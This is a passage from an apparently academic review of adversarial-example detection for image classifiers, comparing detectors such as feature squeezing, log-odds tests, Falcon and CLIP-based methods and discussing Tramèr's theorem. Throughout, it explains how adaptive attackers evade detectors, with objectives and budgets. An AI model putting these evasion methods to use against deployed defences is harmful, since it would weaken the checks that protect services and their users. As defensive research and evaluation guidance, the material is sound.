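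Feature squeezing does better than that, though its published results vary a lot. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) cite CIFAR-10 detection rates of 100% for C&W and 55% for PGD, with a false positive rate under 5%. In *Constructive Noise Defeats Adversarial Noise*, Shen, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured 46% for PGD but only 6% for C&W, at a false positive rate of 5%. The gap for C&W is too large to be chance. The two tests used different networks, and the attack's target margin or the choice of simplified copies may also have differed.

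Both tests detected about half of the PGD examples, far more than Crawford and colleagues' result would suggest. One likely reason is that their network had seen crops and flips in training, so the patterns it uses, and the attacks that add them, survive those changes. Ordinary training does not encourage a network to use patterns that survive colour reduction or JPEG compression, so an attacked image can keep its wrong label after a crop but lose it after compression.

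A defender should then choose changes that the classifier hasn't trained on, but these also disturb clean images more. A more direct test of the prediction would be to group PGD examples by how strongly they affect sibling networks, then run feature squeezing on each group.

An attacker can also train a perturbation to survive the changes a detector makes to an image. Shen and colleagues tested a universal perturbation designed to withstand common alterations such as noise and rotation, and feature squeezing caught 8% of these attacks on CIFAR-10. A small perturbation can evidently survive many of a detector's changes.

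### Adding noise to see what happens

Some detectors add noise instead of removing it. The hope is that the noise will affect the classification of clean and attacked images differently, even if it doesn't restore the right label.

Roth and colleagues built a test on the log-odds, which are the differences between pairs of logits. If $k$ is the predicted class and $j$ is any other class, adding noise $\eta$ to the image $x$ changes the log-odds by

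$$g_j = \big[z_j(x+\eta) - z_k(x+\eta)\big] - \big[z_j(x) - z_k(x)\big].$$

The test averages $g_j$ over many random draws of the noise. For each pair of classes, it then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, both measured on clean images. If the result exceeds a threshold for any class $j$, the test flags the image and suggests $j$ as the true label.

Suppose the cat photograph has logits of 1 for cat, 8 for dog and 0 for truck after a fixed-budget attack, and that these average 3, 7 and 0 when noise is added. The classifier still labels the image a dog, so a detector that compares labels would miss the attack. But the gap between the dog and cat logits has shrunk from 7 to 4, a change of 3. If this change averages 0.5 on clean dog images, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the attacked image's change is 5 standard deviations above the clean average.

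Against PGD, the test detected 99.1% of attacks on a large CIFAR-10 network, with false alarms on 0.2% of clean images. On five ImageNet networks, it detected at least 99.6%, with false alarms on 0.3% to 1.9%. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, it detected 91.6% of C&W attacks, with false alarms on 4.8% of clean images. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues later defeated the test in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020).

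Roth and colleagues found that images attacked with PGD were, on average, slightly further from the nearest decision boundary than clean images (0.37 versus 0.27). Closeness to the boundary therefore does not explain the early results for PGD. Adding noise raised the probability of the true class faster than that of any other class, but never enough to make it the highest. They describe a narrow cone around the adversarial direction, surrounded by images that the network labels correctly.

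In the toy model, the log-odds test would fail completely because the classifiers are weighted sums. Random noise moves the margin up as often as down, so the average change is zero for both clean and attacked images. The test works on real networks because their response to a perturbation depends on the rest of the image. The test therefore doesn't show whether the perturbation contains useful features. Roth and colleagues write that the method works whatever the origin of adversarial examples.

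Falcon, the detector of Shen and colleagues, protects commercial image recognition services that return only labels and confidence scores. It needs two queries per image:

1. A pair of networks, trained only on clean images, compresses the image and reconstructs it. The difference between the image and its reconstruction becomes the noise pattern. It is concentrated in fine texture and edges.
2. A third network chooses how strongly to apply the pattern. Its training rewards strong noise but penalises a large change to the image.
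3. The service classifies the image with and without the noise.
4. Falcon adds two numbers: 1 if the label changed and 0 if it didn't, plus one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists of probabilities. A high total means that the image was probably attacked.

With the probabilities from the feature squeezing example, the attacked cat photograph would score about 1.66 and the unaltered one about 0.001.

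The two parts of the score complement each other. In one test, checking only whether the label changed gave an AUROC of 0.94 for C&W and 0.85 for PGD. The cosine part alone gave 0.89 for C&W and almost 1 for PGD. Combining the two gave 0.96 for C&W and 0.99 for PGD. Many PGD images keep their wrong label when Falcon adds noise, but their probabilities shift enough to reveal the attack.

Shen and colleagues tested Falcon on services from Baidu, Tencent, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Google, using four attacks that don't need access to a service's internals. At a 5% false positive rate, Falcon detected between 78% and 96% of the attacks, depending on the service and the attack, while feature squeezing detected between 6% and 48%. Each test used only 100 photographs, so a 5% false positive rate means about five images.

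Shen and colleagues' explanation is weaker than their results. They argue that adversarial examples are close to the decision boundary and so tolerate less noise. This fits minimum-norm attacks but conflicts with Roth and colleagues' measurements for PGD. Falcon also works better with its own pattern than with Gaussian noise, which didn't reliably affect attacked images more than clean ones. If closeness to the boundary were the whole explanation, the kind of noise should matter less.

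### When a second classification adds information

A second classification takes time, so it should add information that the first doesn't. In October 2026, Kalita and Singh tested this in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* They classified each image unaltered and then after each of six mild changes: a 2-degree rotation, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint Gaussian noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression.

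Label stability is the share of the six altered copies that keep the original label. Confidence deviation is the average amount by which the highest probability changes. The consistency score is the average of label stability and one minus the confidence deviation. If five of the six copies keep the label and the confidence changes by 0.09 on average, the score is (0.833 + 0.91)/2 = 0.87.

The mathematics starts with what it takes to change a label. Let $\gamma$ be the margin of the original image, and let $\Delta_i$ be the amount by which the change to the image moves the logit of class $i$. If the label flips from $k$ to $j$, the new logit of $j$ must be at least as high as that of $k$:

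$$z_j + \Delta_j \ge z_k + \Delta_k, \qquad\text{so}\qquad z_k - z_j \le \Delta_j - \Delta_k.$$

The gap $z_k - z_j$ is at least $\gamma$, because $\gamma$ is the gap to the closest rival. For a displacement of a given length, the difference $\Delta_j - \Delta_k$ is largest when one logit rises by some amount $a$ and the other falls by $a$. The difference is then $2a$ and the length is $\sqrt{2}\,a$. Therefore

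$$\gamma \le \Delta_j - \Delta_k \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2.$$

For any classifier and any change to the image, the label can therefore flip only if the logit displacement is at least the margin divided by √2. The original cat photograph has a margin of 2, so a flip requires a displacement of at least 1.41. After the minimum-norm attack the margin is 0.1, and a displacement of 0.07 could be enough. After the fixed-budget attack the margin is 7, and a flip requires a displacement of at least 4.95. Comparing labels therefore suits the detection of minimum-norm attacks.

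The first classification already provides the margin, so a second one can add information only if the displacement differs between images with the same original logits. On clean data, it hardly differs. Kalita and Singh grouped images by margin and tested whether the displacement could separate the classifier's correct answers from its mistakes within each group. The AUROC was 0.515, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

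As a result, consistency was worse than plain confidence at finding mistakes on clean images. On networks pretrained on ImageNet, with only the last layer trained on the new data, the AUROC was 0.819 for consistency and 0.876 for confidence. The gap was smaller on networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10, with 0.904 for consistency and 0.920 for confidence. For the pretrained networks, computing the consistency score took about 8 to 15 times as long.

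The six changes also differ in how often they cause false alarms. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression changed 21.7% of the pretrained networks' labels, compared with 9.8% for rotation, 9.1% for blur, 6.1% for noise, 2.8% for brightness and 2.5% for contrast. JPEG moved the images only half as far in L2 distance as the brightness change did.

Kalita and Singh also use the inequality to set a margin above which a second classification will almost certainly agree with the first, based on displacements measured on unlabelled images. At a guaranteed error rate of 5%, this rule covered 23% of images, and the label of a covered image flipped in 0.02% of all cases. On CIFAR-10, however, it covered 1.2% of images for the pretrained convolutional networks. The guarantee applies only to the six mild changes and to data like the calibration images, so it doesn't protect against an attacker.

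Attacked images are different because attackers manipulate the margin itself. Kalita and Singh predicted in advance that consistency would beat confidence here, then attacked 14 CIFAR-10 networks with PGD. The AUROCs for separating clean images from attacked ones were:

| Score | L∞ budget 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, with low values suspicious | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
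| Consistency score, all six changes | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Label stability alone | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.709 |
| Consistency score, Gaussian noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Movement of the last hidden layer | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

As predicted, the consistency score beat confidence in all 42 runs at every budget. This result overstates its advantage, because confidence with its sign reversed would beat it at the two larger budgets. The real advantage of consistency is that its sign stays the same at all three budgets, so the defender doesn't have to guess whether the attacker will produce low or high confidence.

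At 8/255, nearly all the attacked images had higher confidence than the clean ones, yet their labels were less stable under the mild changes. According to the inequality, those changes must have moved the attacked images' logits unusually far. But with Gaussian noise alone, the attacked images were more stable than the clean ones, which supports Shen and colleagues' decision to replace such noise with a tailored pattern. The noise in this test was very faint, though. Roth and colleagues could still use random noise because they measured which way the logits moved instead of whether the label changed.

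These results also count against the strong form of the prediction, that comparison detectors catch only model-specific examples. In Crawford and colleagues' experiments, PGD produced almost no model-specific examples on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. If the same is true of these 14 networks, a detector that caught only such examples would have an AUROC near 0.5, well below the 0.73 that consistency reached. The fall from 0.83 to 0.73 as the budget grew fits a weaker form of the prediction, in which feature-using examples are harder to catch. It also fits a simpler explanation, that larger budgets produce examples with larger margins, whose classifications are harder to change.

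The detector in the last row of the table measures how far the six changes move the activations in the last hidden layer. It did better than any comparison of labels or confidences, so reducing each classification to a label and a probability discards much of the evidence. PACA benefits for a similar reason, because it examines the pattern of the classifier's gradient instead of a single score.

Kalita and Singh also tested an attacker who knows about the detector. The attack raised the classifier's error on the true label while a second term, with weight λ, penalised any instability under the six changes. They ran it on four of the networks:

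| L∞ budget | Weight λ | Attacks that change the label | AUROC of consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

With λ = 5, the attacked images look more stable than clean ones, but few of them fool the classifier. Kalita and Singh conclude that this attacker can make an image fool the classifier or make it look stable, but can rarely do both. The AUROC of 0.09 therefore overstates the problem for the defender, because it counts every attacked image, including the 94% that kept their label.

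The setting λ = 1 is more worrying because, at 8/255, it still changed 86% of labels and reduced the AUROC to 0.67. A detector that weak would raise many false alarms if it were set to catch most attacks. The test used only one objective and 20 steps, and Kalita and Singh do not claim that the detector is robust.

### A different classifier as the second reader

A filter changes the image but not the classifier, which still uses any fragile patterns that survive. In the toy model, a second classifier that used only the strong coordinate would expose most of the attacks that averaging misses, regardless of the attacked features' frequency.

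The two views imply different choices of second classifier. If perturbations exploit accidents of training, a sibling network is good enough. If they use features, a sibling is a poor choice because it uses many of the same features. In Nakkiran's experiment, a detector that compared labels with a new sibling would have missed more than half of the ordinary PGD examples but fewer than 2% of the model-specific ones.

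Under the features view, a detector should therefore use a second classifier that relies on different patterns, preferably robust ones. But the two classifiers will also disagree about some clean images. *Natural Jammers* compared ordinary and robust networks on ImageNet. In each pair of one ordinary and one robust network, the two disagreed on at least 12% of the photographs, with one right and the other wrong. A detector that compared only their labels would have flagged at least that share of clean images.

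Osakabe, Aprilpyone and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Detector with Robust Classifier*, avoid a strict comparison of labels. They run an ordinary network and a robust one on each CIFAR-10 image, join the two sets of logits and train a small detector on the result. The detector can learn which disagreements are normal. They trained it on 8,000 clean and 8,000 attacked images for each attack, then tested it on 2,000 of each:

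| Attack | Accuracy of the ordinary network | Accuracy of the robust network | AUROC of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10.0% | 88.2% | 1.000 |
| C&W | 10.0% | 91.1% | 0.952 |
| JSMA | 10.4% | 74.3% | 0.952 |
| FGSM | 55.7% | 81.2% | 0.805 |

The detector does worst on FGSM, the weakest attack. Osakabe and colleagues explain that many FGSM images fool neither network, so the two networks agree on them. An earlier detector based on distances between activations reached 0.994 on FGSM but only 0.727 on C&W.

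The robust network in this experiment classifies images after a program shuffles the pixels within small blocks according to a secret key. Its accuracy is 88.2% under PGD, only slightly below its 91.6% on clean images, presumably because the attacks were aimed at the ordinary network and shuffling disrupts their pattern. The network may still depend on fragile patterns that the attacker didn't target. The result shows that a second classifier with different weaknesses is useful, but not that it has to use robust features.

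CLIP and other vision-language models learn from descriptions, so they may use different patterns from a network trained only on class labels. This makes them seem well suited to providing the second classification. However, two detectors from late 2026 use CLIP both as the classifier under attack and as the source of evidence.

In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far detect attacks on CLIP by using the same model with different prompts. The attack targets the image's similarity to prompts such as "a photo of a ship", while the detector measures its similarity to a fixed set of general prompts in seven categories. The detector also makes three slightly altered copies of the image, by shifting, blurring or changing the contrast, and measures how much the similarities change. A small network combines 43 measurements into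 one score.

Under the features view, this could work because an attacker needs to move the image only towards one class name. A real photograph of a ship would also match descriptions of water, metal or vehicles, but a photograph of a frog altered to be classified as a ship may not. If the perturbation added every feature of a ship that CLIP recognises, the general prompts would not reveal the attack.

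On CIFAR-10, with one version of CLIP, the detector had an AUROC of 0.989 for PGD and 0.996 for C&W, compared with 0.900 and 0.704 for confidence alone. When trained only on PGD, it had an AUROC of 0.904 for C&W. Much of the improvement came from comparing altered copies. With only the category measurements, the detector caught 74% of PGD attacks at a 5% false positive rate. Adding stability measurements raised this to 88%, and using all the measurements raised it to 93%.

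But general prompts don't always beat confidence. On Tiny ImageNet, with another version of CLIP, confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.995 for detecting C&W attacks, while the response profile had 0.917.

Wan and Yang compared several detectors on identical attacks on CLIP. One of them pads the edges of the image and compares the results. Another filters the image's frequencies and measures how CLIP's internal representation changes. Their own detector, VoteAlign, doesn't alter the image at all and uses CLIP's activations from a single pass. With thresholds set for a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detection rates were:

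| Detector | PGD, 40 steps | APGD, standard error | APGD, margin-based error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 21.5% | 35.8% | 34.8% |
| Frequency filtering | 76.6% | 98.8% | 18.6% |
| Padding | 95.6% | 99.8% | 59.1% |
| VoteAlign | 99.97% | 100% | 99.5% |

The two APGD columns use the same budget, 3/255, but maximize different losses. With the standard loss, the attack keeps gaining by raising confidence in a wrong class. The margin-based loss measures gaps between logits relative to their overall spread, so the attack gains little from making all the logits larger. Changing the loss alone cut the detection rate of frequency filtering from 98.8% to 18.6%. A filter that works on one attack can therefore fail on another with the same budget and target, and neither view of perturbations predicts this from the budget alone.

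VoteAlign's results show that internal activations can reveal more than a second classification does, at least when the defender can train on attacked images. They don't show how well CLIP would work as an independent second classifier. Testing that would require making images that fool an ordinary classifier, then comparing its labels with CLIP's. CLIP would have an advantage because the attack wouldn't be tailored to it, but some attacks would still go undetected if both models relied on the same fragile patterns.

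## Detection against an attacker who knows the detector

Most of the detection rates so far were measured on attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. A detector can withstand an attacker who knows how it works only if it checks for a property that every adversarial example must have.

The noise view suggests that adversarial examples fall outside the distribution of natural images. This pattern comes from the attacks researchers have tried, and an attacker who knows the detector can search for images that look more ordinary. The features view suggests looking for a conflict between fragile and robust features. That conflict is harder for an attacker to avoid, but a detector can find it only by reading the robust features correctly. By definition, adversarial examples share only two properties: they are close to a natural image, and the classifier labels them wrongly. A detector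 that could recognise every wrong label would need a good deal of information about the right one.

### Ten detectors re-tested

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. Three used a second neural network, three used principal components, two used statistical tests, and two blurred the image or randomly switched off parts of the network. Against a strong attack, six of the ten did much worse than originally reported, even when the attacker did not know about the detector. The network that Metzen and colleagues attached to a classifier caught 99% of simple attacks. Against the C&W attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and falsely flagged 28% of clean images.

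An attacker with full knowledge got past all ten. Five detectors gave no extra protection, three gave slightly more, and two helped only on simple data sets. The average L2 size of a successful perturbation shows what evading the detector cost the attacker:

| Detector | Data set | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier class (Grosse and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
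| Density (Feinman and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Uncertainty (Feinman and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Uncertainty (Feinman and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Attached network (Metzen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |

At a size of 3.81, people can begin to notice the change to a digit. On CIFAR-10, even the fivefold increase was invisible.

Keeping the detector's parameters secret hardly helped. Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker half of the training data to build a substitute for the outlier-class network, while the defender used the other half. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as with no detector, and its perturbations were only 4% larger.

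Some of the supposed differences between clean and attacked images also disappeared. Feinman and colleagues expected adversarial examples to lie in regions with little training data, but on CIFAR-10, 80% of the C&W examples had a higher density score than the original photographs. The maximum mean discrepancy, which Grosse and colleagues had used to compare batches, didn't separate C&W examples from clean CIFAR-10 images even with 10,000 images. Carlini and Wagner concluded that there were "no known intrinsic properties" that distinguish adversarial examples from ordinary images, though the failure of ten detectors can't prove that no such property exists.

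### How a detector yields a classifier

Tramèr (2022) gave a more general argument in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. He proved that a detector that withstands every attack within a budget of ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands every attack within ε/2.

The theorem treats the classifier and its detector as one system, which either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on an image $x$ with true label $y$ if it labels $x$ as $y$ and, for every image within distance ε of $x$, either outputs $y$ or rejects the image. Rejecting $x$ itself counts as a failure, since otherwise a system that rejected everything would be robust on every image.

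The new classifier receives an image $\hat{x}$, which may have been attacked, and does the following:

1. It runs the system on $\hat{x}$. If the system gives a label, the classifier outputs that label.
2. If the system rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ for one that the system accepts, and outputs the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, it guesses.

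Now suppose the system is robust on $x$ at budget ε, and an attacker moves $x$ to $\hat{x}$ using a budget of only ε/2. If the system accepts $\hat{x}$, it must label it $y$, because $\hat{x}$ is within ε of $x$. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, the search will find something, because $x$ itself is within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ and the system accepts it. The search may stop at some other accepted image $x'$, but the triangle inequality limits how far away that image can be:

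$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon.$$

The system accepts $x'$, which is within ε of $x$, so it must label $x'$ as $y$. The classifier is therefore right in both cases, which makes it robust at ε/2 on every image where the system is robust at ε.

In the toy model, for example, the strong coordinate's natural values are +1 and −1. A system that rejects every other value, and otherwise outputs the sign, withstands any shift of up to 1.8. If an attacker can shift values by at most half as much, 0.9, and moves a +1 to 0.3, the system rejects 0.3. The classifier then searches within 0.9 of that value, from −0.6 to 1.2. The only accepted value in that range is +1, which gives the right label.

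Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. He also proves the converse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a defender can build a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any image within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. If computing time doesn't matter, the option to reject therefore doubles the perturbation size a defender can withstand.

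The theorem also limits every detector in the toy model. With an L∞ budget of 0.1, an attacker can shift the mean of every weak coordinate to zero. Only the strong coordinate is then useful as evidence, so no classifier can be right more than 95% of the time. By the theorem, no detector can make a system robust on more than 95% of images at a budget of 0.2. Rejecting every image whose strong and weak coordinates conflict achieves 94.9%, which is almost the best possible but no better than a classifier that ignores the weak coordinates.

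### Checking published claims

Tramèr used the theorem to test whether published detection results were plausible. Most papers report missed attacks and false alarms instead of the share of images on which the whole system is robust, but that share must be at least

$$1 - (\text{clean error} + \text{false positive rate} + \text{share of attacks missed}).$$

For example, Raghuram and colleagues reported a CIFAR-10 detector that missed at most 19% of attacks with an L2 budget of 4, at a false positive rate of up to 20%. The classifier's error on clean images was 5%. Together, the classifier and detector should be robust on at least 1 − (0.05 + 0.20 + 0.19) = 56% of images. By the theorem, they would yield a classifier with 56% accuracy at a budget of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10% accuracy at that budget.

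He made the same comparison for 14 detectors, including several that earlier sections described:

| Detector | Data set | Detector's budget | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Best known classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
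| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L∞, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

The claims for 12 of the 14 implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed at the time, but none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. More likely, their attacks were too weak. Most papers tested only fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered every attack.

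Passing the check doesn't show that a detector is robust. The log-odds test of Roth and colleagues passed easily because a classifier with 79% accuracy already existed, but an attacker who knew the test later reduced its detection rate to zero.

The theorem doesn't prove that robust detection is impossible, either. The search in step 2 covers so many images that no practical method can complete it for a neural network. A defender could reasonably say that a classifier this slow might well outperform every practical one. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to turn extra computing time into robustness, and that robustness seems to be limited by a lack of training data, which his construction doesn't add. His reply is a plausibility argument, which a new technique could overturn.

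The theorem also concerns the worst attack within a given distance of the original input, so it doesn't conflict with high detection rates against attackers who don't know about the detector. It applies only to distance measures that obey the triangle inequality, so it doesn't cover attacks that paste a visible patch onto an image.

### Nearby adversarial examples as a sign of a genuine image

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, looked for a property that an informed attacker would find hard to imitate. Natural images keep their label under random noise, but a small perturbation in the right direction changes it. Fawzi and colleagues' result on random and chosen directions explains how both can be true. Yu and colleagues proposed treating the two properties together as evidence that an image is unaltered.

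The detector runs two checks on each image. It adds Gaussian noise and measures how much the class probabilities change. It also runs its own attack on the image and counts the steps needed to change the predicted label. It rejects the image if the probabilities change too much or the attack takes too many steps. An ordinary adversarial example just across the decision boundary should fail the noise check. If the attacker pushes the image further across to make it stable under noise, the detector's attack should need more steps to bring it back.

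Yu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using an attacker who knew both checks and had an L∞ budget of 0.1, often enough to cause visible distortion. The false positive rate was 20%. With one setting of the attack, the noise test alone caught 58.5% of attacked images and the step count for a chosen target class caught 20.5%. With another setting, they caught 6.6% and 72.4%. Evading one check seemed to make the attack easier to detect with the other. The combined detector caught 49% in the worst case, while feature squeezing caught almost none.

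Even if the 49% detection rate is accurate, it offers little protection. With one attack per 10,000 images, the detector would raise about 4,000 false alarms for each attack it caught. At a false positive rate of 10%, the worst-case detection rate fell to 26.4%. Checking a clean image took about five seconds. Yu and colleagues acknowledged the false alarms and the running time, and did not claim that the detector was immune to informed attacks.

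In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could avoid this trade-off. They found images that the network misclassified and that were both stable under noise and close to a decision boundary. Under the original rules, these images reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of them. The researchers suspected that the attack in the original test had failed because it combined four goals in one objective, which made good solutions hard to find. They also found that its version of PGD lacked a standard step.

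Natural images have both properties, so a misclassified image could in principle have both too. Yu and colleagues measured only how hard it was for their own attack to find such images.

### What the two views explain

These failures are unsurprising on the features view, because in the toy model an attack of the right size leaves an image with ordinary weak coordinates and an ordinary margin. Tramèr and colleagues found something similar on CIFAR-10 when they attacked Roth and colleagues' log-odds test. The test relied on standard attacks either stopping too close to the boundary or overshooting it, but an attacker who knew the test could make adversarial images that matched the confidence and stability of natural ones.

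But evading a detector doesn't prove that a perturbation uses features. In the toy model, the attacker of the overfitted classifier shifts 1,000 coordinates of pure noise by 0.2, which raises their average square from 1 to 1.04. By leaving out about 5% of the shifts, the attacker can keep the average square at 1 and still move the margin by 38 instead of 40. The perturbation is as uninformative as before, but a detector that measures the average square can't detect it. The failures of early detectors are therefore evidence against the claim that noise must leave a detectable trace, but not against the idea that some perturbations are noise.

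Defenders of the noise view can reply that an attacker who knows the detector may need a larger perturbation or have to accept a less confident error, and that some attacks will fail. Many attacks did fail in the adaptive tests of PACA and of Kalita and Singh's consistency score, although each test used only one form of objective. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the increase in perturbation size needed to evade detection ranged from almost nothing to fivefold, for the uncertainty detector on CIFAR-10.

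Carlini and Wagner's explanation of that increase fits both views. To evade the uncertainty detector, an attack has to work no matter which units the network switches off. They found this about as hard as making an attack that transfers to another network, which on CIFAR-10 took a perturbation about four times as large as usual. If transferable attacks mostly use features, the detector mainly made model-specific attacks useless and forced the attacker to change the features, though the change was still too small to see.

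In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) draw on both views, assuming that adversarial examples leave the surface of natural images and also exploit non-robust features. Their method tests a batch of queries instead of a single image. It measures how widely the classifier's internal features spread and how they respond to added noise, then compares the results with those for clean images. Ten attacked images with an L∞ budget of 4/255 were enough for almost certain detection. Zhou and colleagues report that the method also withstood an attack designed against it.

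Tramèr's theorem concerns single images, so it doesn't rule out detecting attacks by testing a batch of images. But a batch test doesn't identify which images were attacked. As Zhou and colleagues note, it can also give a false alarm when harmless changes affect the same measurements.

### What a sound test must include

A test against an informed attacker is necessary but easy to get wrong. By 2020, nearly all new defences came with one. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested 13 defences from leading conferences, not all of them detectors, and found every one weaker than claimed. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) reduced accuracy to 0% on four more detection defences, with none of the attacks detected.

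*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it. If the defender changes the defence, the attacker must be allowed to adapt the attack again. A failed attack is weak evidence of security. For example, Carlini and Wagner's first attack that used knowledge of the uncertainty detector left 60% of the images detected, but an attack with a better objective succeeded 98% of the time.

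Researchers should also try several attacks and count an image as safe only if all of them fail. Suppose one attack evades a detector on half of the images and another evades it on the other half. Testing either attack alone would give a detection rate of 50%, but an attacker who can choose between them can evade the detector on every image.

A test of an image-only detector needs an attack that targets the detector and the classifier together, even though they are separate programs. Because one such detector may protect several classifiers, the test should cover each of them. If the defender plans to keep the detector secret, a further test should use a substitute detector that the attacker has trained. Carlini and Wagner found that detectors that work directly on pixels are especially weak against strong attacks, so good results against FGSM, or on MNIST alone, are little evidence that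 such a detector is robust.

Tests of a score-based detector should include attacks that aim for the middle of the range of clean inputs' scores, even if the detector flags both unusually high and unusually low scores.

In November 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far published a direct comparison. They attacked each detector through its own score and counted the successful adversarial examples that it accepted, with the threshold set for a false positive rate of about 5%:

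| Detector and attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, L∞ budget 8/255 | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Energy, L∞ budget 8/255 | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Separate verifier, L∞ budget 8/255 | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Separate verifier, L2 budget 3 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

Using the energy, which is computed from all the logits, gave almost no more protection than using the confidence alone. The verifier did better because its training included attacks on both networks. When those attacks were left out of training, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.817 to 0.010. We would expect this under the features view, since training on attacked images teaches a network to rely on patterns that are harder to reverse.

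The last row shows why a test should cover more than one norm, although part of the drop comes from the size of the L2 budget. The L∞ budget allows perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image and 5.2 on a larger STL-10 photograph (96 by 96 pixels). The L2 budget of 3 therefore allows larger perturbations than the L∞ budget on CIFAR-10 but not on STL-10, which probably explains why the verifier resisted the L2 attack better on STL-10.

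False alarms should be measured as carefully as missed attacks. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%, along with the full ROC curve. Wan and Yang set a good example with VoteAlign. They fixed its threshold on 50,000 clean images, used it unchanged for five attacks, and counted false alarms on another 100,000 clean images. They observed a false positive rate of 0.027% and calculated that the true rate could be as high as 0.037%.

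A version of GeoDetect whose threshold was set to give a 0.5% false positive rate on ImageNet flagged 57% of clean satellite images as adversarial. VoteAlign's tests still don't include an attacker who knows the detector, whereas the final evaluation in *GraphRectify* uses attacks on both the classifier and the detector.

Finally, a paper should report the robust accuracy of the whole system, so that readers can compare it with ordinary classifiers. On CIFAR-10, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier had a clean error of 7.0% and a false positive rate of 5.6%, and it missed 57.2% of attacks. From these figures, Tramèr's formula gives a robust accuracy of about 30% at 8/255. This implies a classifier with 30% robust accuracy at 4/255, and one with 79% already existed in 2022, so the verifier's result is plausible but modest. The adversarially trained network that Crawford and colleagues tested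 kept 61.6% accuracy at the full 8/255 without a detector, although against a different attack and with lower accuracy on clean images.
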